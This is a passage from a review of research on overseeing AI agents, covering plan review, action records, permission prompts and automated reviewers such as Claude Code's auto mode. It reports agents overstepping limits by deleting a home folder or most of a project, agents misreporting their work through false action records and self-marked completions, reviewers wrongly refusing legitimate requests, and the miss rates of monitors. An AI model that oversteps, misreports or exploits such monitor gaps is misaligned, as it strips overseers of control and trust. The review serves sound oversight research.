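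The second set of trials involved 99 real people in 150 sessions, 50 for each task. Every session produced a finished result because people made sure of it. Users preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work. Satisfaction with the process was lowest for related work, at 3.1 out of 5. Those users often had firm views about how to organise the papers and had to instruct the agent step by step.

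Communication broke down at some point in 65% of the sessions with real people. The agent worked without saying what it was doing, didn't report that it had finished, or summarised its work badly. In 40% of sessions it lost track of the situation, for example by repeating questions the user had already answered. People usually got a better result anyway, but they had to make up for the agent's poor collaboration.

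Shao and colleagues also compared free interaction with strict turn-taking, using 20 professionals for each of two tasks. On each task, 14 of the 20 preferred free interaction. That split could be due to chance, but average satisfaction was also higher with free interaction.

### Training a model to ask

Developers often train language models on ratings of single responses. A guess at what the user meant can earn a better rating than a question, because a question doesn't deliver anything yet. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead scored each response by where the conversation was likely to go next. For each possible response, a second model played the user for the next few turns. The response's score was the average, over several such simulated conversations, of

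success at the task + a rating of how engaging the conversation was − a penalty for length.

Training then made high-scoring responses more likely. A question can score well if its answer leads to a better result two turns later. In one example, a user asked for a program to split a text file into words. The original model wrote a program that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences, and its program passed every test.

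Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and compared it with the same model given a written instruction to ask questions. They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance with simulated users. One trained version solved 13.0% of programming problems, compared with 11.0% for the instructed model, and 16.5% of mathematics problems, compared with 12.5%.

A separate test used questions that earlier researchers had labelled as ambiguous or clear.

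| Model | Asked for clarification when the question was ambiguous | Asked when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

Training made the model much better at noticing ambiguity, but also much more likely to ask for clarification it didn't need. If one question in ten were ambiguous, about four in five of its requests would be unnecessary.

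In a study, 201 online workers each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM rated their documents 8.5 out of 10 on average and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. Those who used the model with the written instruction took the longest, and one complained that it asked "the same questions over and over", which suggests that telling a model to ask questions is not enough to make it ask good ones. However, everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so people using the original model couldn't stop early if its first draft was good enough.

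### What simulated users cannot show

Simulated users make this kind of training practical. In Collaborative Gym, failures that were common with simulated users were generally also common with real people (rank correlation 0.80). But agents overlooked the limits of their tools and surroundings in 28% of real sessions and only 13% of simulated ones. Simulated users also let tasks reach the step limit, whereas real people kept working until they were finished.

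A simulated user answers every question immediately and never gets bored or annoyed. Trials with simulated users therefore can't measure how much an interruption disturbs someone, or whether a tired person would still read the plan. The simulated user's goal is also fixed in advance, while Cocoa's users often changed theirs when they saw what the agent had found. Such trials are better for ruling designs out than for showing that they work, because a design that fails with a patient, well-informed partner is unlikely to do well with a busy one.

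### An experiment with 2,234 people

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) randomly assigned people to work with either another person or a GPT-4o agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace. The agent could send messages, edit text, and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an ad. Participants weren't told until afterwards whether their partner was human, but 94.5% of those with an agent guessed correctly. These figures come from the October 2026 revision of the paper.

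| Outcome | People with an agent, compared with people working in human pairs |
|---|---|
| Ads per person | 50% more |
| Quality of text, on a seven-point scale | 0.32 higher |
| Quality of images, on the same scale | 0.14 lower |
| Variety of text | Lower |
| Messages sent per person | 56% more |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Share of text work done by the partner | 58%, compared with 50% |

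The first row counts ads per person, so the 50% increase is not an increase in output per team. One person with an agent made about three-quarters as many ads as two people working together. That is impressive if the second person can do other work in the meantime.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them nearly five million times. The two groups of ads didn't differ significantly in clicks, cost per click or reading time. Better text was associated with more clicks, so the agent's stronger writing may have helped slightly, but not enough to produce a significant difference overall.

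People wrote to the agent mostly to give instructions and make plans, and made less small talk than people in human pairs did. Participants whose messages to the agent stuck to the task tended to make better ads, while human pairs who had friendlier conversations tended to make more ads. Ju and Aral didn't assign anyone a style of communication, so these correlations may exist because more capable participants wrote differently.

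The experiment compared an agent with a human colleague as a partner. It had no group of people working alone, so it can't show whether either partner is better than none.

### Comparisons with the person alone and the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that did include those comparisons. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before language-model agents were common. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) examined newer experiments with generative AI. Both reviews measure differences in standard deviations, using the statistic Hedges' g.

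| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 74 papers | 420 papers |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second comparison is with whichever did better alone in each experiment, the person or the AI. On average, combinations did better than people alone, so this comparison does not show that they did worse than both, though each paper contains a sentence that could easily be misread that way.

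In the 2024 review, people and AI working together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same method for different tasks, people identifying birds scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Combinations did better at creating something (+0.19) than at choosing between options (−0.27), though the gain for creative tasks wasn't clearly different from zero.

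These results are only a rough guide to shared work with agents, because in over 95% of the systems the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task into separate parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which discusses the 2024 review, argues that research on human–AI interaction should explicitly address how people learn.

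In the 2026 review, experiments that divided the work between a person and an AI had better results than those that didn't, whether the pair was compared with the person alone or with the better of the person and the AI. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. The review also used AI agents to search for the papers and extract the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

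### Joint work with better models

The value of correcting an agent falls as the agent makes fewer mistakes. CowPilot's figures imply that people rescued roughly 90% of the tasks that GPT-4o would have failed. If people also spoiled 5% of the tasks the agent would have completed (an invented figure), they would add about 44 percentage points to the success rate of an agent that succeeds 48% of the time alone. With an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the rescues and the spoiled tasks would roughly cancel out, and the person's time would be wasted. Most of the agents in these trials ran on GPT-4o, and much stronger models were available by late 2026, so the gains from correcting errors are probably smaller now on the same tasks.

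A person can still improve on a stronger system's answers if the two make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* gives this explanation for a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems diagnosed written cases most accurately. But pooling judgements works best when they are independent, and someone who has watched the agent reach its answer may well have adopted its mistake.

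Preferences are different, because even a perfect booking agent has to find out where the employee wants to board the shuttle. The two reviews probably offer little evidence on this, since people in most of the earlier one's experiments chose from a fixed set of options, often with one correct answer. Collaborative Gym fits the distinction fairly well, as it found the largest advantage for joint work in travel planning, which depends heavily on personal taste. An agent can learn some preferences from past bookings and ask about others at the start, which takes far less of a person's time than watching every step. Closer collaboration is more useful when people form a preference during the work, as many of Cocoa's users did.

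Some people also want to do part of the work for its own sake, which is a reason to share the task however capable the agent is. In interviews before Cocoa was built, doctoral students said they wanted to keep the reasoning and synthesis for themselves. One said that ideas came from tinkering with papers, and that "the process is as helpful as the final result".

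## Trials of reviewing an agent's plan and its record of actions

Someone who doesn't want to share the work with an agent can hand over the whole task and review either the plan before the agent starts or the record of its actions after it finishes. This can take less time than working alongside the agent, but it protects the person only if they notice the mistakes.

### What plans and action records contain

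Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a *plan mode*, in which the agent reads the existing code without changing it, then writes a plan that lists the files it intends to change and describes the changes. Once the person approves the plan, it becomes the agent's instructions. The agent needs file names and commands from the plan, while the person needs to know what will change and what could go wrong.

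A web-browsing agent's action record contains its steps, reasons and screenshots, and may also include a final answer and short summaries of groups of steps.

It is hard to choose how much detail to put in a plan or a record of actions. If the ticket agent takes 60 steps and the document lists them all, the buyer may skim past the line for the $15 audio guide. A summary such as "chose two Saturday tickets and paid" is true and quick to read, but it leaves out the audio guide.

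An agent writes its plan before it has seen everything it will encounter, so the plan depends on assumptions that the agent may not have written down. A language model can also write tidy, confident steps for a plan that won't work.

### Trust in plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 online participants and six simulated errands. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. It wrote a plan and then turned each main step into a single action. One group could edit the plan, a second could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent worked, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

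Three of the initial plans were good and three had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the 63 people who could not change anything, and the results the agent then achieved.

| Task | Initial plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
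| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

Trust was high for every plan and had little to do with the outcome. Most people trusted the currency plan, which always failed as written. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one of them out. The tutorial had explained this rule, and using the "Split step" button would have fixed the plan, but only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result.

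He and colleagues call trust calibrated when a person trusts a good plan or distrusts a flawed one. Only 3% to 27% of each group had calibrated trust in the flawed plans. These figures somewhat understate how well people judged the plans, because the flawed credit card plan usually worked and trusting it was reasonable. Trusting the Japan trip plan counted as calibrated because the plan was good, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have spotted by reading the plan.

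Editing also damaged good plans, lowering their average quality from 5.0 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, groups that couldn't edit the plan got 89% to 95% of results correct, compared with 75% to 82% for groups that could. Control during the work was more useful, since people could reject a wrong itinerary when it appeared. It raised the share of correct Japan trips from about 5% to about 22%. Over all six tasks, people with both kinds of control got 56% right and people with neither got 54%, so the extra mental effort improved accuracy very little.

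The experiment is good evidence that people can read a plan, find it sensible and miss a flaw that ruins the result, although newer agents would avoid many of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors. Participants also had a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result, and someone exchanging $10,000 of their own money would presumably read more carefully.

### How ten developers read plans

Felder, Cena and Chen (*WAYPOINT*, 2026) asked ten people who use coding agents how they review plans. Six skimmed them, limited their reading time or just accepted them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to check the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line. Another skipped a section, though reading it would have saved 30 minutes of trouble during deployment.

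Careful reading wouldn't have solved every problem the developers described. One plan depended on a connection that a network restriction blocked, and the restriction was mentioned only deep in another team's wiki. Another developer said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". A reader who doesn't know about a constraint has no reason to question a plan that ignores it. A third developer had found that repeated confirmations trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

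The ten came from the researchers' professional networks, so the counts don't show how common these habits are. They do suggest that plan review can fail either because people don't read the plan or because the plan omits information they need to judge it.

### Structured plans in Waypoint

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an extension for a code editor, to deal with both problems. It instructs the agent to write a plan in which the reader can see:

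- which code and documents the agent inspected, and which it couldn't reach
- each important assumption, labelled as seen in the code, taken from an outside source, due for a later test, or unsupported
- each important decision, with the reason for it and the alternatives the agent rejected
- criteria for finished work, some for the agent to test and some for a person to judge.

Commands and code details stay hidden until the reader opens them. The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a criterion, then send the plan back for a new version.

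In an experiment, 16 developers planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. The features were a trash folder for deleted bookmarks and a way to arrange bookmarks by hand. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and an ordinary plan mode for the other. Half worked with Claude Code and half with Codex. The developers stopped after accepting a plan, and the agents later implemented all 32 plans without human help.

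| Outcome | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Feeling of control, out of 5 | 4.13 | 3.25 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, out of 5 | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Average time for the agent to implement the plan | 21.7 minutes | 15.0 minutes |
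| Average cost of implementation | $4.15 | $3.29 |

Participants asked for 21 rounds of revision under each condition, so extra rounds don't explain the longer reviews. They made more requests with Waypoint (83 compared with 54), and more of these concerned the software itself. Being able to comment directly on a passage probably helped, as one participant said it saved copying text into a chat.

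Participants felt more in control and more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a quiz about the plan and the code. The quiz had only three questions, so it could easily have missed a difference. Because the experiment had no planted errors, it couldn't measure how often participants would catch them. It is therefore unclear whether their greater willingness to let the agent proceed was justified.

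### Whether the agents did what participants asked

All 32 implementations passed every test of the required behaviour. So did 16 more that agents produced without a plan, so these tests couldn't reveal any benefit from planning. The tests also missed serious omissions. One agent using an ordinary plan stopped after the server-side work and left out the planned web and mobile changes, but its code still passed.

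Felder and colleagues therefore traced 51 specific participant requests that had been included in an accepted plan. One participant, for example, wanted the trash folder to show how many days remained before each bookmark disappeared, and the finished screen showed this. The agents carried out 31 of 33 requests with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with ordinary plans.

Six of the seven unfulfilled requests under ordinary plans concerned how the agent should work, such as running planned tests or delivering the feature in stages. One participant had asked for a final comparison of the software with every requirement, which the agent never made. The seventh request concerned the structure of the code.

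The difference may have little to do with better review, because Waypoint also gives the implementing agent separate instructions to test each criterion and record the evidence. Those instructions alone might explain why it skipped fewer checks. The requests came from only 13 people and differed in kind between the two conditions. The agent also produced the evidence itself and marked 161 criteria as complete. Another 49 needed a person's judgement and remained unchecked.

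### From approval to finished work

Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira, has used plan approval in its own engineering. Its HULA system reads a Jira task, writes a plan, waits for an engineer to approve it and then writes the code. According to *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (2024), HULA produced plans for 527 of 663 tasks, and engineers approved 433 of them, or 82%. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) reports that engineers merged 56 changes into Atlassian's code, about 13% of the approved plans.

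A high approval rate for plans is therefore a poor guide to how much usable work will follow. The plans may still be good, since an agent can write bad code from a good plan. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* later reported about 900 merged changes, but that doesn't show how often HULA succeeds without the number of attempts.

An agent may also depart from its plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied this in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent whose standard instructions contain a four-stage plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it, and check the fix. They scored how closely each run followed the plan by multiplying three fractions and taking the cube root:

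- the share of planned stages that the agent reached
- the share of planned stages that it first reached in the right order
- the number of planned stages divided by that number plus any unplanned kinds of stage the agent added.

An agent that found the code, fixed it and stopped would score the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.63.

All four models departed from the plan, in different ways. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. Devstral-small usually completed all four stages but added others, such as running the project's existing tests. Even when the researchers told it to fix the bug before reproducing it, the model tended to reproduce the bug first. Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models. Models did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan.

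Some departures from the plan were sensible. In a few cases, an agent following the standard plan wrote a faulty test and then kept changing the code without getting it to pass, whereas the same model without a plan skipped the test and fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance shouldn't be the goal. Also, the system's designer supplied the plans they studied, rather than a user approving them, and stronger models may follow instructions better.

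A plan is weak evidence of what an agent did. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who treated plans as proof of the work and reviewed the code less. That is risky unless they have another way to know where to look, such as a list of the agent's departures from the plan.

### Missed errors in Magentic-UI's action record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first appears to cover the pizza, tuna-recipe and aquarium sessions with Magentic-UI that Mozannar and colleagues had already reported, but the newer paper adds failure rates for the person and agent together. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, they failed 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe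 lists and 10 of 12 price comparisons.

The recipe count is generous. Only one list was fully correct, but the researchers also accepted three reasonable lists they hadn't expected and one with an error the participant noticed but didn't mind.

In six of the price comparisons, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants affected noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

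In the failed pizza order, the record listed three items in the basket when the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the record. To catch the error, the participant needed to compare the record with a screenshot or the live page, because reading the text more carefully would not have exposed it.

Participants called the full record long and repetitive, and many looked only at the final answer unless something seemed odd. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

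### Flowchart, citation and specification displays

The second study compared three shorter displays, which the researchers prepared by hand from real runs. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display was a short written explanation with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions behind it. Participants could still open the full record. With each display, they judged two wrong answers and one right one.

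| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a sensible method can contain a bad step. For example, finding two aquarium prices and subtracting one from the other is a sound method even when one of the prices is a guess.

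The specification avoided some of this by drawing attention to the requirements for the answer. One participant liked that it showed what the agent had failed to find. Others felt lost without the sequence of events. Participants went back to the full record eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. Every display was at least one participant's favourite and another's least favourite.

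The ranking of the displays is tentative. Each display was tested on different tasks, so the specification might have done best because the errors in its tasks were easier to find. The percentages for wrong answers also correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, so a few different judgements could change the order.

### Faster checking with the same catch rate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full record. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text or screenshot, and further links led to the original website. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

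The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations and includes a small correction for sample size. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary record and 230 seconds with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference gives a g of −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means that the new interface was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

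| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For accuracy, it runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. For time, it includes the possibility of no difference, so the faster checking is plausible but uncertain. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. It also seems to have been calculated as if each judgement came from a different person, which would make it too narrow.

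The published averages imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. The new interface's small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, because participants rejected a right answer twice with the ordinary record and never with the new interface. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

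The change in confidence is worrying even though its interval is wide. With the ordinary record, people who accepted an answer were more confident when it was right (5.0 on average) than when it was wrong (3.6), so low confidence was a useful sign of error. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside requirements marked complete caused this. The ticks relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete still got one.

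A catch rate of 54% also makes review inefficient. If an agent got one task in five wrong and each check took just under four minutes, a person would spend about 35 minutes checking for every error they found.

### Choosing what to show

These studies support showing assumptions, requirements and sources near the top, with links to the full record. The assumptions should be the most prominent, because an estimated price or an unsupported belief about the code can ruin the result even when every step looks sensible, and people are unlikely to search a long record for something they don't know is there. Requirements give the reader a standard to check against. Sources show whether a price came from the official website or from a search engine's AI summary, which mattered to several participants.

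The interface should also distinguish "not found" from "contradicted". If the agent couldn't find the youth price, the reader may know it or be able to look it up, but if the official website gives a different price, the answer is wrong. Participants wanted to change an assumption, such as a price, and have the agent continue from there instead of repeating the whole task. Some assumptions are important enough for the agent to ask about when they come up.

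Waypoint's agents wrote their own lists of assumptions, but people prepared the displays in the action-record studies. Automating those displays would add mistakes, and an agent can't list an assumption it hasn't identified as one. A separate model or an ordinary software test could check the requirements, so that a tick doesn't depend only on the agent's assessment of its own work.

The evidence for these recommendations comes mostly from interviews and from experiments with 12 or 16 people, nearly all of them experienced with agents. Such studies are useful for learning why people miss errors, but they are poor at measuring how much a design helps. The third study had 24 wrong answers for each interface. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 70% would take about 140 for each interface, and more if each participant judged several.

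## Trials of permission prompts, standing rules and automated review

A check just before each action can catch mistakes that couldn't be foreseen during planning and that the action record would show too late, but only if the reviewer can recognise a bad action.

A coding agent asked to tidy up a project might decide to delete a folder called "old-data". With a permission prompt, the person decides whether to allow that one deletion. A standing rule of "allow" or "never" settles it in advance, and with automated review, a separate AI model decides. Products often combine all three.

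### What can go wrong with prompts and rules

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes most approval prompts in current products as a raw command on a single line, which leaves the person to work out what the command will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents harming files or of flaws that could allow such harm. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's whole home folder, because the command line reads "~" as the home folder. Someone approving the command would have needed to know this to spot the mistake.

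A standing rule can outlast the situation it was meant for. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Rules can also be hard to withdraw. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that once Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had permission to delete files in a folder, the user couldn't revoke it during that session. Only six of the 21 research designs they surveyed clearly let people change or revoke a permission.

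A plain-language rule such as "never delete anything" also needs software that recognises which actions count as deleting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into such categories from their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed.

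### Automated review in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code's automated review is called auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent needs no review to read or search files, edit files inside the project, or do anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule. The reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, and changes to files outside the project. Agents usually delete files with a shell command, so the reviewer would check the deletion of "old-data" even though the folder is inside the project. Auto mode also ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.

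The reviewing model first gives a quick yes or no and is told to block the action if in doubt. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again, reasoning step by step. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve the action. It also interprets consent narrowly. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository, the reviewer should stop the agent from deleting branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

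When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach or asks the person. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to permission prompts.

Anthropic measured the errors of an early version on two sets of its employees' work: 10,000 actions from ordinary use and 52 real cases of overreach.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach missed |
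|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then step-by-step reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The extra reasoning removes most of the unnecessary blocks but lets more overreach through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases were actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

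How often a block is correct depends on how common overreach is. If 10 of every 1,000 checked actions are overreach, a reviewer with these error rates blocks about eight of them and four harmless actions. If only one in 1,000 is overreach, it still blocks four harmless actions, so most of its blocks are mistakes. Mistaken blocks are tolerable when they only make the agent try another way, but more annoying when they stop the work.

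OpenAI's Codex uses a different boundary. Its agent works freely inside a *sandbox*, which limits the files and network connections it can reach, and the reviewer considers only requests to act outside it. If "old-data" is inside the sandbox, the agent can normally delete it without review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the arrangement with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent then found another way in four cases and asked the user in three. In a test with invented cases of overreach, the reviewer refused 90.3%.

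A reviewer can also protect people by refusing too many requests. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by showing automated reviewers the same action with and without valid authorisation. Two of the eight reviewers judged all 160 test cases correctly. In a larger test of 1,215 requests, the best reviewer made one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. Requiring a second reviewer to agree removed the wrong approval, but the second reviewer vetoed 171 legitimate requests. A high blocking rate therefore means little without knowing how often the reviewer also blocks harmless actions.

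### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) directly compares human and automated review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

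| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the person's decision to the automated one would have stopped only six more commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The people's rate is also well below the 25% at which asking became worthwhile in the earlier worked example, though that threshold depends on invented costs.

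People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the rate for automated review stayed flat. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop looks like lost concentration, but the article doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts might have been the ones who clicked fastest.

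Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support making auto mode the default. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's article doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how often the testers and the automated reviewer refused harmless ones. It calls the participants "professional testers", but a chart caption reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) calls them "paid developers", so their experience with such commands is unclear. Willison, a software developer, agrees that automated review is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11%.

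The codebase was also artificial, so the testers had none of their own work to lose and may have assumed that a company wouldn't let them destroy anything important. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a careful developer would catch a dangerous command in their own project. But the gap between people and automated review is about 75 percentage points, and more realistic stakes seem unlikely to close all of it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be good advice despite these results, since someone expecting such a change is probably more alert than a tester halfway through an unrelated task.

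### Yan's experiment with everyday errands

Yan tested all three designs on 113 American adults who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and personal errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an automated reviewer let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

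| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent, including setting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review with prompts | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than prompts and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the difference from prompts remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

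The automated reviewer in this experiment couldn't block anything. It referred all seven overreaching actions to the person, so the 53.9% is how often people refused them. It also referred three of the 11 necessary actions: moving a promotional email to the bin, paying for a ride to the airport, and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Blocking everything it referred would have stopped all the overreach, but also those three necessary actions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a reviewer that can block actions by itself, as Claude Code's can.

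Standing rules worked poorly mainly because people seldom used them to allow or block actions outright. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them. These made up most of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

"Ask" was a sensible choice for deletion, since a "never" rule would have protected the timesheet but also blocked two necessary deletions. It was less useful for private information, where every action that day was overreach, but the 23 of 35 people who chose it couldn't have known that in advance.

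People with standing rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who were prompted about every action. For the timesheet, the figures were 17 of 29 and 12 of 34. This difference is harder to explain. Some of the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so didn't see those prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest, but not by enough to explain the whole difference. Even if people would have refused every overreaching action that their rules settled without a prompt, the approval rate would still have been 54% (133 of 245).

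People who had set rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the main risks, but Yan didn't collect their reasons. Yan recruited more than half of this group later, without random assignment, but that doesn't seem to explain the result. The original random sample had a 25-point gap in blocking between rules and prompts, although only 16 people in that sample had standing rules.

Approving overreach wasn't always a mistake from the person's point of view. In the group that saw every prompt, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people might appreciate it. If that action is excluded, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

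### Why people did so much better in Yan's experiment

People refused 60% of overreaching actions in Yan's study, which asked them about every action, but only 14% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Session length explains part of the difference. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes and had at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers had already answered 50. But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands.

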